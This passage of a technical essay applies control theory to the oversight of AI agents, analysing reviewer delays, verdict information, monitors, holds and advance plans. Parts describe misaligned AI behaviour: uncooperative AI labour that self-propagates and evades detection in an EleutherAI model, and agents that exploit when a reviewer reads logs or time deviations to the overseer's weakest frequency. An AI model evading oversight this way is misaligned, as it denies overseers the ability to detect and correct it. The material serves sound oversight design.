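The bound applies to the best possible overseer. One who simply corrects in proportion to the deviation fails much sooner. Let k be the strength of the response:

dx/dt = p·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

If k is below p, the deviation grows faster than the corrections reduce it, so k must be larger than p. But the corrections must also arrive in time. For a wave of frequency ω, a self-feeding deviation responds to a correction with a lag of half a cycle minus arctan(ω/p). The delay adds ωτ. For the loop to be stable, the total lag at the crossover frequency must stay below half a cycle, so

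ωτ < arctan(ω/p)

The arctangent of a positive number is always smaller than the number itself, so the right side is less than ω/p. The condition therefore requires ωτ < ω/p, or

pτ < 1

If pτ is 1 or more, no frequency satisfies the condition, so no value of k can stop the deviation from growing. A weak response lets it grow steadily, and a strong one makes it swing back and forth by increasing amounts. With a delay of 30 minutes, proportional correction fails if the doubling time is 30 × ln 2 = 20.8 minutes or less.

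The range of workable strengths narrows well before that point. Its upper end is p/cos θ, where θ solves tan θ = θ/(pτ) between 0 and 90°. The table gives the range for a 30-minute delay and the lowest peak of |T| any overseer can achieve.

| Doubling time | Least peak of \|T\| | Strengths k that work, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| no growth | 1 | 0 to 3.14 |
| 2 hours | 1.2 | 0.35 to 2.9 |
| 1 hour | 1.4 | 0.69 to 2.7 |
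| 30 minutes | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.3 |
| 24 minutes | 2.4 | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| 20 minutes | 2.8 | none |
| 10 minutes | 8.0 | none |

If errors doubled every 24 minutes, an overseer would have to set k between 1.7 and 2.1 per hour without knowing p exactly, and that range would vanish whenever the queue lengthened by a few minutes. The overseer with k = 1 per hour had a comfortable margin against ordinary disturbances, but fails when errors double in less than about 42 minutes, because k is then below p.

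Two rules in *Limitations for SISO systems* give the same figure. A loop needs a bandwidth of at least about 2p to control growth at rate p without a peak of |T| above 2, while the delay limits its crossover frequency to below about 1/τ. Both conditions can hold only if pτ is below one half, which with a 30-minute delay means a doubling time of at least 42 minutes. An overseer who also responds to the trend, or who keeps track of corrections under way and predicts the growth, can control faster growth than one who only corrects in proportion to the error, but none of these methods can bring the peak of |T| below e^(pτ).

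### Limited stopping power

So far the overseer could correct as strongly as the formulas required. Real overseers have a maximum. Let u be the rate at which corrections change the count, and U the highest rate they can achieve:

dx/dt = p·x + u, with |u| ≤ U

At full strength, the deviation shrinks only if p|x| is below U. By the time the overseer's response to an observed deviation takes effect, the deviation has grown by a factor of e^(pτ). If no correction is already under way, recovery is therefore possible only while

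|x| < (U/p)·e^(−pτ)

Three doublings within the delay shrink the recoverable range to an eighth. Suppose each case that the reviewer decides allows a correction of at most 1 out-of-scope action an hour. At 12 cases an hour, U is 12, and the largest deviations from which the overseer can recover are:

| Doubling time | With no delay | With a 30-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 35 | 29 |
| 1 hour | 17 | 12 |
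| 30 minutes | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 minutes | 2.9 | 0.36 |

In the last row, a count of 5 instead of 4 is already too large an error to correct. The count varies by more than that from hour to hour by chance, so no alarm based on it could go off early enough. Faster growth shrinks the range of correctable errors in two ways, by reducing both U/p and the delay factor. Doubling the number of reviewers only doubles this range, unless it also shortens the delay. Shortening the delay by the time an error takes to double also doubles the range.

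Stein points out that limited control can stabilise an unstable system only within some range. Beyond it, the system diverges whatever the controller does. A limit on how fast the controls can move has the same effect, and there is little warning before the system diverges. In Stein's simulation of the X-29 with such a limit, the aircraft responded normally to small commands, but once the control surfaces were moving at top speed, a slightly larger command made it diverge.

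The Saab Gripen, a fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, may have shown this in practice. A prototype crashed on landing on 2 February 1989, in one of its first test flights. Stein cites media reports that the hardware had worked and that the control laws had become unstable when the control surfaces reached their speed limit. The official investigation had not finished when he wrote, so his account is weak evidence of the cause. Saab had already redesigned the control laws, but Stein expected only a limited gain, because a controller that demands less speed from the surfaces has less available bandwidth and so, by the Bode integral, performs worse.

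An unstable system also needs its controller all the time. If the overseer of a stable agent leaves for an hour, disturbances go uncorrected for that hour. If the agent is unstable and its deviations double every 10 minutes, the same absence multiplies every existing deviation by 64.

### A model of misbehaviour and repair

The closest thing to a quantitative model of this race in AI is one that EleutherAI published in 2026. It covers years rather than minutes and models the AI labour used to build the next AI systems. Some of that labour is uncooperative, meaning it tends to produce successors that are harder to oversee and correct. Uncooperative labour comes either from cooperative labour by accident ("leakage") or from existing uncooperative labour ("self-propagation"). The model's unit of time is how long AI labour takes to grow by a factor of e, which is about 7 months at the central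 estimate.

Repair takes place in two steps. Monitoring adds to a stock b of problems that developers have observed but not yet fixed, and repair moves problems from there to a stock s of fixed ones, at a rate ρ (rho):

b′ = new observations − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

The last term in each line appears because the model measures both stocks relative to total AI labour, which keeps growing. EleutherAI estimates ρ at about 1.27 from five of Anthropic's reports on its models, in which scores for known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months. At that rate, developers take almost six months on average to fix a known problem, and at any time they have fixed about 56% of what they have observed. The central estimate is that they observe half of all misbehaviour, so they have fixed about 28% of all misbehaviour, and only this fixed part limits uncooperative labour.

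With these central values, the uncooperative share rises from 5% and settles at about 25% of AI labour, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as the start of high risk. Leakage turns about 6% of cooperative labour uncooperative, and repair intercepts 28% of that, which leaves between 4 and 5%. The share would stay there if uncooperative labour couldn't propagate itself. But it reproduces as fast as cooperative labour, and after repair each generation passes on 72% of itself, so R is 0.72, which is below replacement. This copying raises the share to about 16%. The rest of the rise comes from evasion, because a larger uncooperative pool puts more work into escaping detection and lowers the fraction that developers observe and fix. With a somewhat lower repair rate, the share would grow without limit.

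In this model, the delay between observing an error and repairing it matters less than the amount of monitoring. Keeping the share below 10% takes either about three times as much monitoring or a repair rate about six times higher. Even extremely fast repair leaves the share at about 8%, because developers can't fix what they haven't observed.

EleutherAI's model doesn't describe waves of different frequencies and isn't a test of the Bode integral. The e^(pτ) bound doesn't apply to it because its repairs happen at a constant rate instead of after a fixed delay, so some take effect almost at once.

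EleutherAI lists many weaknesses in its own model. Several of the most influential values, including the speed of self-propagation and the advantage of evasion over monitoring, rest on weak proxies or broad theoretical arguments. The model holds leakage and repair rates constant and assumes that repairs never hit cooperative labour by mistake. EleutherAI designed it for small uncooperative shares and considers it less informative above 10%, where its central result lies. Across a wide range of sampled values, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of cases. The model also treats all misbehaviour as self-propagating. If only a tenth of it is, the share settles at about 1.5% instead of 25%.

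## Checking whether the limits apply to an AI agent

The calculations so far assume that the agent responds in proportion to each correction, behaves the same way from week to week, and has only one count that matters. They also assume that disturbances to that count don't depend on what the overseer does, and that deviations stay small. No AI agent fits this description, so the exact formulas don't hold precisely, but several of the limits behind them need much weaker assumptions.

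### Agents that respond out of proportion, and change

An agent's instructions matter most in borderline cases. Suppose many cases are borderline when the count is near the target of 4 out-of-scope actions an hour, so each correction there has four times its intended effect. Corrections have much less effect further from the target. An overseer with k = 1 then acts near the target like one with k = 4. This is above the stability limit of 3.14 per hour, so small swings grow until the count is outside the sensitive range most of the time. The count then keeps swinging by a fixed amount, even though the linear formulas put k = 1 well below the limit.

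Such a loop has no single value of S at each frequency, because it responds differently to small and large disturbances. A swing with one period can also set off swings with other periods. The values of S calculated earlier therefore hold only for deviations small enough that doubling a correction roughly doubles its effect. An overseer can find out how small that is only by trial.

Agents and their overseers also change over time. A developer updates the model, the agent accumulates notes, and reviewers tire towards the end of a shift. Sandberg and Bernhardsson's version of the Bode integral covers changes that repeat in a regular cycle. For linear loops that vary over time in other ways, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Discrete-Time Control and Filtering Limitations* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves a balance in time instead of frequency, which fixes an average penalty over a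 long run. Because this weaker limit applies to the long-run average, an overseer may do better than it for a week. A value of S measured before a model update may also be wrong afterwards.

### A trade-off that needs no waves

The trade-off behind the Bode integral doesn't depend on assigning frequencies to an agent's conduct, which can seem artificial because that conduct consists of separate acts.

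Every possible pair of disturbances to two successive readings of the count can be plotted as a point, with the first disturbance on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. The overseer can't change the first reading, because no correction is in force yet, but can shift the second by an amount that depends on the first. This moves all the points on any one vertical line up or down by the same distance, so the points still cover the same area. This holds whether the shift is proportional to the first reading, jumps at a threshold or is computed by a neural network.

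The overseer can still remove part of a disturbance if it resembles the previous one, as it does under random drift. Subtracting the first reading from the second removes the part they share but leaves the part that is new in the second.

For longer records, the counterpart of area is differential entropy, which measures how widely the possible values spread. Doubling the spread in one direction adds one bit. *A Nonlinear Version of Bode's Sensitivity Integral* (Iglesias and Zang) shows that, for linear loops, the Bode integral amounts to the difference in entropy per step between what enters the loop and what comes out. *Nonlinear extension of Bode's integral based on an information-theoretic interpretation* (Zang and Iglesias, 2003) extends the idea to a class of nonlinear systems.

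Martins and Dahleh (2008), in *Feedback Control in the Presence of Noisy Channels*, then derived a conservation law. Feedback that acts only on the past can't reduce the total randomness that disturbances bring into the loop. It can only move that randomness to other times or, where frequencies are well defined, to other frequencies. If the loop is stable and its statistics are steady, the law takes a familiar form:

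(1/2π) ∫ log₂ S(ω) dω ≥ Σ log₂ λ

The integral runs from −π to π, with ω in radians per step. Each λ is the factor by which a self-feeding error grows in one step. S is now the square root of the ratio of the deviation's recorded spectrum to the disturbance's, so we can compute it without a formula for the overseer. Bode's equality is now an inequality, so an unusual overseer can do worse than the linear balance but never better.

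The overseer in this result can be any system whose output doesn't depend on future inputs, including one that learns. But the agent must still be linear. For AI, it would be more convenient if the restriction applied to the overseer instead, because the agent is usually the part that people understand least.

Yüksel (2018) considers Zang and Iglesias's conditions somewhat restrictive and, in *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels*, gives a limit that also covers nonlinear agents. Let J be the factor by which one step stretches a small region of the agent's possible states. To keep the spread of those states from growing exponentially, the overseer must receive at least as many bits per step as the long-run average of log₂ J. This requirement becomes Bode's formula when the agent is linear, every error in it grows, and the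 noise is Gaussian. If small deviations double in a quarter of the steps and stay the same size in the rest, the overseer needs at least 0.25 bits per step.

Two of Yüksel's conditions are hard for an AI agent to meet. The first is that different states must never lead to the same next state. An agent that starts every task afresh breaks this condition, but this helps the overseer because the restart erases old deviations without anyone having to observe them. The second is that the effect of a correction must not depend on the agent's state. An agent that reads instructions probably breaks this condition too, and the required rate then also depends on everything the overseer has done before, which makes it much harder to calculate.

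Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, assume the least of all. They write the deviation e at step k as the disturbance d plus the effect z of all corrections so far. The effect z can be any function of past deviations, so neither the agent nor the overseer needs to be linear or unchanging. Given the past, z is a known number, and adding a known number doesn't change a spread. Knowing the past can only narrow a spread. Writing h for the entropy, these two facts give

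h(e) ≥ h(e given the past) = h(d given the past)

For a given entropy, the bell curve has the smallest typical size (the square root of the average square), so

typical size of e ≥ 2^h(d given the past) / √(2πe)

where the e under the root is the number 2.718. If the unpredictable part of each disturbance follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the right side is simply σ. If the overseer knows only what happened up to six steps ago, the same argument gives the floor of 2.4σ that random drift has with a 30-minute delay. That floor therefore holds for any agent whose conduct splits into a disturbance and a response to past corrections.

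The argument does not cover a hold, in which the overseer examines an action before it takes place. The effect of a hold depends on the present disturbance as well as past ones, so the first line of the proof does not apply.

Frequencies have no meaning when events are rare. If an agent goes out of scope once a month, there is no rate that could oscillate, so the sensitivity function S does not apply.

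### How many bits a verdict carries

Martins and Dahleh (2005), in *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback*, ask what happens when the overseer can pass on only so much information. Let C be the channel capacity of the link between the agent's observed conduct and the correction, in bits per step. Then

total reduction ≤ C − Σ log₂ λ

The total reduction is the average of log₂(1/S) over the whole frequency band, with frequencies where S is 1 or more counted as zero. The subtracted sum is the information the overseer uses to contain unstable growth. If an error doubles at each step, the overseer must learn one more bit about its initial value per step to keep the error within fixed bounds. The overseer can use only the remaining information to respond to new disturbances.

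In the running example, the reviewer decides 12 cases an hour, or 2 in 10 minutes. A verdict of "approve" or "reject" carries at most 1 bit, so 10 minutes of verdicts carry at most 2. If errors double every 10 minutes, holding them takes 1 bit, and 1 bit is left for reduction. The reviewer can spend that bit on a deep cut in a narrow band or a shallow cut in a wide one. The inequality from the conservation law then sets the least amplification elsewhere, which must make up for the bit of reduction and the bit of growth together:

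| Share of the band reduced | Deepest possible cut | Least amplification of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| a tenth | to about 1/1,000 | 4.7 times |
| a quarter | to 1/16 | 6.3 times |
| half | to 1/4 | 16 times |

The 30-minute delay, which the capacity bound leaves out, makes all of this worse. It spans three doublings and by itself forces an eightfold peak.

Real verdicts carry less than 1 bit. If a random 11% of them are wrong, each carries only half a bit, so the two verdicts just cover the growth and leave nothing for reduction. Verdicts also carry less information when most of them are the same. A reviewer who rejects one case in 20 sends at most 0.29 bits per verdict, even if every verdict is correct, and a reviewer who approves everything sends none.

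Yüksel calculates how badly a loop fails when its capacity falls short. Suppose a fifth of the verdicts are wrong, which leaves 0.56 bits per step against the 1 bit that doubling errors require. In the long run, the chance of finding the deviation within any fixed limit, however generous, is then at most 56%. (An actual agent would reach its ceiling of 360 actions an hour, where the growth stops and the theorem no longer applies.)

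Capacity is unlikely to be the tightest limit where overseers write out their corrections, since a sentence of instructions can carry far more than 1 bit. Capacity matters most where people click through a queue of approvals. Giving these reviewers more answers to choose from may help as much as adding another reviewer. If they choose among four equally common answers instead of two, and make no errors, each case carries 2 bits instead of at most 1.

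### Overseers who wipe the slate clean

Nonlinear overseers can do some things that no linear one can. Suppose a burst raises the count from 4 to 7 actions an hour for exactly one hour. The linear overseer who corrects cumulatively, with k = 1 and a 30-minute delay, keeps a running total of the deviation from target. Because the burst ends by itself, this total must eventually return to zero, so the count must fall below target by as much as it rose above. The agent takes 2.6 extra actions during the burst and 2.6 too few afterwards.

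Now suppose the overseer resets the running total to zero whenever the count crosses the target, which engineers call reset control. When the burst ends, the overseer withdraws all the tightening at once, and the withdrawal takes effect half an hour later. The shortfall is now only 1.1 actions, followed by a rebound of about 0.2.

The same rule does harm when the disturbance lasts. Suppose the rate jumps permanently from 4 to 8 an hour at noon, and the overseer has k = 3. The overseer sees the count reach its target at 12:50. Resetting the total to zero then removes tightening that the new tasks still require. The count jumps from 0 back to 8 at 13:20 and is almost 12 by 13:50.

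An overseer who uses resets is not bound by the rule that overshoot must balance undershoot. The inequalities of Martins and Dahleh still apply, because they cover any overseer who acts only on past information.

### Moving the cost to another output

An overseer can measure many aspects of an agent's behavior, such as out-of-scope actions, refusals, spending and report length. *Sensitivity Analysis of Networked Control Systems via an Information Theoretic Approach* (Okano, Ishii and Hara, 2008) extends Bode's formula to loops with several inputs and outputs and with nonlinear elements. If the limit applies only to the total over all outputs, an overseer might hope to keep out-of-scope actions steady by letting report length vary more, which does little harm.

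This works less often than it seems to. The overseer can correct out-of-scope actions using only past readings, so readings of report length are useful only if they help predict later out-of-scope actions. If the two are unrelated, the sliding-points argument applies to the out-of-scope actions alone, and their average of log S can't fall below zero. If reports get shorter 20 minutes before a burst of out-of-scope actions, the overseer does gain, but only because it has advance information. Where errors are self-reinforcing, the amount their growth adds to the average of log S can also sometimes shift from one output to another.

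Stricter instructions usually lead an agent to take fewer out-of-scope actions but refuse more often. This trade-off is easy to mistake for the one the Bode integral describes, but it is between two average levels and would remain even if the overseer had no delay.

### Agents that anticipate their overseer

The theorems assume that a disturbance does not respond to the controller, but an agent that has learned how its overseer works may adapt its behavior to the overseer. If the agent knows that a reviewer reads only the last minute of each half hour of the log, it can act outside its scope during the other 29.

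Such an agent can also choose its timing. Against the cumulative overseer with k = 1, a swing at the most amplified period, 2.7 hours, leaves six times as much deviation as a daily swing of the same effort. If the overseer doubles k, the most amplified swing leaves 24 times as much as a daily one. Against such an agent, the overseer should judge a loop by its peak amplification rather than its average.

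When the agent adapts, the limits are still lower bounds on the deviation, but they are too optimistic because the agent can cause far more deviation than the bound. S also loses its plain meaning, because the disturbance the overseer faces is no longer what the agent would do without oversight.

Anticipation can also help, because an agent that expects a correction may avoid the behaviour, as drivers slow down where they expect a speed camera. This effect has no delay, since it comes before the act. Theorems about feedback can't settle whether it outweighs evasion, because that depends on what the agent is trying to do.

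### When a single act matters more than any average

If an agent deletes a company's only copy of its records, it hardly matters how small its average deviation was. Part of this objection has a technical answer, because limits exist for the largest deviation as well as for averages. In *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020), Fang and Zhu bound the maximum of the error signal for a linear agent under any overseer that acts on the past and keeps the loop stable:

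largest error ≥ ½ × (product of all growth factors above 1) × 2^h(d given the past)

Suppose the unpredictable part of the disturbance is equally likely to take any value between −3 and 3 an hour. Its entropy is log₂ 6, so the bound is 3, and no overseer can guarantee a smaller error. If errors also double at each step, the bound is 6.

However, deleting the records is a single action that barely changes the hourly count, so S can be excellent on the day it happens. For harm of this kind, the only useful figure from the earlier calculations is the delay itself, because a correction comes too late to stop anything the agent can complete in 30 minutes. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use S as the only measure of safety, but it doesn't show that slow feedback can do more than the theorems allow.

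### Training and the waterbed metaphor

People who train AI models sometimes speak of a waterbed effect when removing one fault brings out another. For example, *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) examines biases about race, gender, religion and profession together, and reports that reducing a targeted bias can make untargeted ones worse.

The Bode integral doesn't imply that training a model to change one trait will change others. The integral concerns how a quantity swings over time in a loop that corrects it repeatedly, whereas a round of training changes the levels of many traits once. No frequencies are involved, and nobody has shown that the traits add up to a fixed total. When other traits do change, a more likely cause is that the same parts of the model serve several purposes, so changing them for one purpose affects the others.

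The evidence also fits poorly with a fixed total. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings of "leveling down" in image and language tasks, where models became fairer by performing worse for every group. In one comparison of two models, *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) lists only changes for the worse: more false statements, more contradictions within an answer, vaguer wording and less willingness to correct a mistaken premise. A conservation law would require a matching improvement, whereas a side effect can be pure loss. Unlike the limit set by the Bode integral, a side effect might also be entirely avoidable with better training.

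The theorem can apply to training when a developer repeatedly retrains a model in response to user reports. Suppose a model is too compliant, so the developer makes the next version stricter. Users then complain about refusals, and the developer makes the version after that looser. This is a feedback loop with a delay of months, and late corrections can cause strictness to swing from one version to the next.

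### Measuring S with known deviations

A team can find out whether oversight reduces or amplifies swings by introducing harmless deviations at a known frequency and observing what happens to them. This test doesn't require a model of the agent.

In the running example, a small program could make the agent create empty files outside its project folder at a rate that swings between 0 and 4 an hour. This adds a swing with an amplitude of 2 files an hour to the agent's ordinary conduct. The team runs the test once with corrections in force and once with the reviewers' verdicts recorded but not applied. In each run, it measures how much the total out-of-scope count swings at the program's frequency. The swing with oversight divided by the swing without it is |S| at that frequency. The team repeats the test with several periods, for instance 24, 6, 3, 2 and 1 hours.

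Chance variation decides how long this takes. If out-of-scope actions occur independently of each other, the relative error r of the estimate is given roughly by

r² = 2(m₀ + m₁)/(A²N)

Here A is the size of the introduced swing, N is the number of agent-hours in each run, and m₀ and m₁ are the average hourly counts without and with oversight. The added files raise the average from 4 to 6 without oversight, and a cumulative overseer brings it back to 4. With A = 2, getting the error down to 10% takes 500 agent-hours per run. Two runs at each of five speeds come to 5,000 agent-hours, which is seven months for one agent or 50 hours for a hundred agents with a reviewer each. The slow swings take longer, because a daily swing has to run for several days no matter how many agents there are.

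An error of 10% is small enough to distinguish a peak of 1.59 from 1. Distinguishing 1.02 from 1 requires an error of about 2% or less, which takes at least 25 times as many hours. If actions come in clusters of three, the number of hours triples.

The test can mislead in several ways:

- Reviewers may recognise the planted files and treat them differently from real cases.
- A regular rhythm is easy to predict. An overseer who notices it can correct in advance, and |S| then comes out too low. Cycles of irregular length make this harder.
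- The planted actions add to the queue at each peak and so lengthen the delay. The team can keep the load constant by withholding as many false alarms, but the result is then too favourable, because real disturbances do fill the queue.
- The agent may behave better when it has reason to think that corrections are in force. The ratio then mixes deterrence with correction.
- A result for one size of swing may not hold for another. Repeating the test at half the size shows whether the loop is close to linear, but takes about 1,800 agent-hours per run instead of 500.
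- Five speeds cover only part of the band. If |S| is below 1 at all of them, the amplification probably lies at speeds that nobody tested.

If the agents copy each other's errors, the run without corrections is dangerous because a planted error could spread. In that case, the team can skip that run and divide by the size of the swing they introduced, provided the program delivered that swing exactly.

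As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of S for the oversight of AI agents. Work connecting control theory with language models has mostly addressed other questions. In *When control meets large language models*, for example, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) describe training from human feedback as a control loop in which the model is the system, people's preferences are the signal and the learning algorithm is the controller.

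*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys the reverse arrangement, where a slow language model supervises fast machinery. Its account also suits a slower trusted model that oversees an agent. The model's thinking time acts as a delay, a failed call as a lost message that leaves the old setting in force, and a plausible but wrong output as a disturbance. If the fast loop can tolerate disturbances up to some size, and the model's errors are likely to stay within that size, the whole system should remain stable, though the remaining error grows with the size of the model's mistakes and the time between its decisions. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

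## Choosing a remedy: waiting, faster monitors, advance notice and fixed limits

An overseer can escape some of these limits without reviewing faster. The agent can wait for a verdict before it acts, or an automatic check can run until the verdict arrives. The overseer can also get advance notice of a disturbance, and a fixed rule can cap what the agent can do before the verdict. Each remedy changes a different part of the calculations.

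| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | the number of actions the agent takes during τ | the agent's time |
| Fast monitor | τ itself, for faults the monitor can detect | false alarms |
| Advance notice | the total that the Bode integral must reach | writing and reading plans |
| Fixed limit | the size of the disturbance, and sometimes its growth rate p | useful work that the limit blocks |

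### Making the agent wait

A hold makes the agent wait for approval before a given kind of action. Suppose it covers 1% of the agent's actions, such as deleting records or sending money, and each of these waits 30 minutes. An action then takes on average

10 + 0.01 × 1,800 = 28 seconds

The agent gets through about 129 actions an hour instead of 360. The slowdown depends on the share of actions held multiplied by the wait. If the rule covered one action in a thousand, the average time per action would be 11.8 seconds, and if it covered one in ten, more than 3 minutes.

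In return, the agent takes no further actions before the verdict, instead of 180, so the delay is very small when measured in agent actions. A deletion that the reviewer refuses never happens.

An agent also sends no new cases to the queue while it waits. Suppose the reviewer in the running example has to decide held actions as well as the 10 flagged cases an hour. If the agent kept working at full speed, it would add 3.6 held cases an hour, bringing the total to 13.6 against a capacity of 12, and the backlog would grow without limit. But the agent stops at each held action, and the reviewer clears all the agent's earlier cases before deciding it. Under the assumptions of the queue formula, the average wait settles at about 10 minutes for both held and flagged cases, and the average action takes 16 seconds instead of 28.

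The wait would be 30 minutes if about nine such agents shared one reviewer who did nothing but decide held actions. Even then, the queue could never contain more than nine cases, so the average wait could not exceed 45 minutes, however many actions the rule caught. A disturbance that would put the overseer further and further behind in an ordinary review queue mostly slows the agents under a hold.

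The agent's surroundings can change while it waits for approval. Suppose the agent asks at noon to delete a folder that nobody has opened for a year. A colleague starts using the folder at 12:10, and the reviewer, who is looking at the request as it stood at noon, approves it at 12:30. The delay therefore still matters, and the floor under random drift applies to whatever changed in the surroundings during the wait. An automatic check at the moment of release, for instance that nobody has used the folder since the request, removes much of this risk.

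Letting the agent do other work during the hold reduces the time lost, but the agent may then build on an action that the reviewer later refuses. Some agents can't safely wait at all. If an agent is keeping a busy web service from overloading, stopping it for half an hour may do more damage than most of its mistakes would.

Holds also fail when reviewers approve actions without reading them, and they don't affect the other 99% of actions. Which actions are held therefore matters more than how long they are held.

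### Fast monitors under a slow overseer

A fast monitor is an automatic check that reacts within seconds and that the slower overseer supervises. Engineers call this arrangement nested loops. The monitor runs the inner loop, which keeps the AI's behavior close to a setting, and the overseer adjusts that setting through the outer loop when the results are wrong.

Shortening the delay helps a lot. The overseer with a strength of k = 1 per hour and a 30-minute delay amplifies a swing with a period of 2.7 hours by a factor of 1.59. A monitor that follows the same cumulative rule with k = 10 per hour and a 10-second delay cuts that swing to 0.23 of its size. The Bode integral is still zero for the monitor's loop, but the amplification is spread over such a wide range of frequencies that it never exceeds 3%.

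The monitor's loop should be faster than the overseer's, because the monitor's lag becomes part of the overseer's loop. If the monitor's crossover frequency is ten times the overseer's, the overseer's phase margin falls only from 61° to 56°. It falls to 45° if the monitor's crossover is three times the overseer's, and to 29° if the two are equal. Engineers usually want an inner loop, such as the monitor's, to be five to ten times faster than the outer one. For an overseer with a crossover of 1 radian per hour, a monitor that responds within a few minutes is fast enough.

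Human movement works in a similar way. In *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed–accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2021) had people steer along a winding trail on a screen while bumps pushed the wheel off course. They also varied the delay and coarseness of the wheel's input. In their model, a fast but inaccurate reflex deals with the bumps, and a slow but accurate planning process follows the trail. The errors from the two added up, and each was the sum of an error from slowness and an error from inaccuracy.

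This suggests giving each oversight loop the disturbances it handles best. A crude monitor is useful against bursts even if a person would judge each case better, because the person's judgement arrives after the burst. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a cyclist can easily tell bumps from bends and knows whether the reflex responded to a bump. An overseer may not know which kind of disturbance is occurring or whether the monitor detected it.

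Cells offer another parallel. Many molecules in a cell have a buffer, a store that takes up the molecule when there is too much and releases it when there is too little. According to *Frequency Domain Properties and Fundamental Limits of Buffer-Feedback Regulation in Biochemical Systems* (2018), faster uptake into the buffer lowers the Bode integral for the whole system, which eases the constraint on the slower feedback. Such a response avoids the waterbed effect in the same way as the cumulative overseer with no lag. A monitor always has some delay, so it can only approach this advantage.

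All of this holds only for faults the monitor can detect. If it detects four fifths of a swing, the other fifth reaches the overseer, whose delay is unchanged and who may amplify it by a factor of 1.59. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also miss the faults the agent tends to make.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked on its own for long periods, and whose steps could each look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not. After several incidents in internal use, OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

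A monitor of this kind is slower than "within seconds" suggests. If a fault becomes recognisable only after 30 actions, the agent has already spent 5 minutes on it when the alarm goes off. The six-delay limit then means that even an ideal correction can reduce only swings that take more than half an hour.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged what they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

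This is encouraging but thin evidence. OpenAI gives no detection rate, did the grading itself, and tested the monitor on the kinds of failure that had prompted it. The company also points out that a replay may not reproduce the original misbehaviour. The post appeared on 20 July 2026, the same day OpenAI's responders linked their own agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less often without weakening it. This tuning is part of the outer loop, which can overshoot like any other feedback loop.

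False alarms can use up the time that a monitor saves. In the running example, there are 6 false alarms among about 356 ordinary actions an hour, a rate of 1.7%. Halving this rate would reduce the cases entering the queue to 7 an hour and, by the queue formula, cut the average delay from 30 minutes to 12. If the rate rose to 2.2%, 12 cases an hour would enter the queue, which is the reviewer's full capacity, and the queue would never reach a stable length. If the monitor paused the agent at every flagged case, then at the original rate the agent would stop after every 6 minutes of work, on average.

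### Learning of disturbances in advance

The Bode integral applies when the overseer learns of a disturbance only through its effects. If the agent files a plan for its next hour, the overseer can see that an unfamiliar type of task is coming and adjust the instructions before the task starts.

Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, calculate how much this can help. In their model, a disturbance takes some time to travel to the system it will disturb. Meanwhile, a separate channel sends the controller a description of it, at no more than C bits per step. For a disturbance that follows a bell curve, the result is

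(1/2π) ∫ log₂ S(ω) dω ≥ Σ log₂ λ − C

As before, each λ is the factor by which a self-feeding error grows in one step. With no advance notice (C = 0), this is the familiar limit. Each bit of notice per step lowers the required total by one bit, so notice can allow reductions that would otherwise require amplification elsewhere.

Advance notice helps because it gives the overseer information, at most C bits per step, about the part of a disturbance that can't be predicted from the past. The agent and the overseer must meet the conditions of Martins and Dahleh's conservation law, except that the underlying entropy inequality doesn't require the agent to be linear.

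The bound is attainable in at least one case. Martins and colleagues consider a channel whose noise follows a bell curve and a system that a stable linear controller can steady. If the channel carries only the unpredictable part of each disturbance, and the controller makes its best estimate of that part from what arrives and subtracts that estimate, the swings shrink by a factor of 2^C at every frequency. An overseer with C = 1 bit per step therefore halves every swing.

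For bell-shaped disturbances, overseers can measure how many bits a plan contains by comparing plans with what happened and calculating the share of the variance they predicted beyond what the log already predicted. A share of three quarters corresponds to 1 bit per step and leaves half of the typical deviation. A share of one half leaves 71% of it, and 90% leaves 32%. Fang and Zhu's error floor also falls, because it depends only on how unpredictable the disturbance is.

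In the earlier example of errors that double every 10 minutes, growth adds 1 bit per 10-minute step to the required total. One bit of advance notice per step would offset this exactly and return the total to zero, as for a stable agent. The e^(pτ) bound would still apply to any misreading of the count.

The formula does not include how early the notice comes, so its upper limit on the benefit is the same for any length of notice. Martins and colleagues describe including the length explicitly as very difficult. In the talk *An Information Theoretic Viewpoint to Performance Bounds of Feedback Systems*, Martins (2006) suggested early-warning systems as an application and listed the role of the delay among the open problems.

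For the ideal late overseer, n minutes' notice shortens the effective delay from τ to τ − n. With 20 minutes' notice, a 30-minute delay works like a 10-minute one, and the overseer can reduce swings that take more than 1 hour, rather than only those that take more than 3 hours. With 30 minutes' notice, the correction is in force when the disturbance arrives.

Zhao, Gupta and Cortes (2015) show in *The effect of delayed side information on fundamental limitations of disturbance attenuation* that information about a disturbance that has already struck can't lower the integral for a stable system. This makes sense because an overseer with a good log can work out past disturbances anyway. Late information can lower the integral for an unstable system, probably because knowing the past disturbance makes it easier to see how much of the present deviation is a growing error.

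Agents do not always follow their plans. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society, 2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can misread the goal when it makes the plan, and it can revise the plan whenever it encounters an error or missing information.

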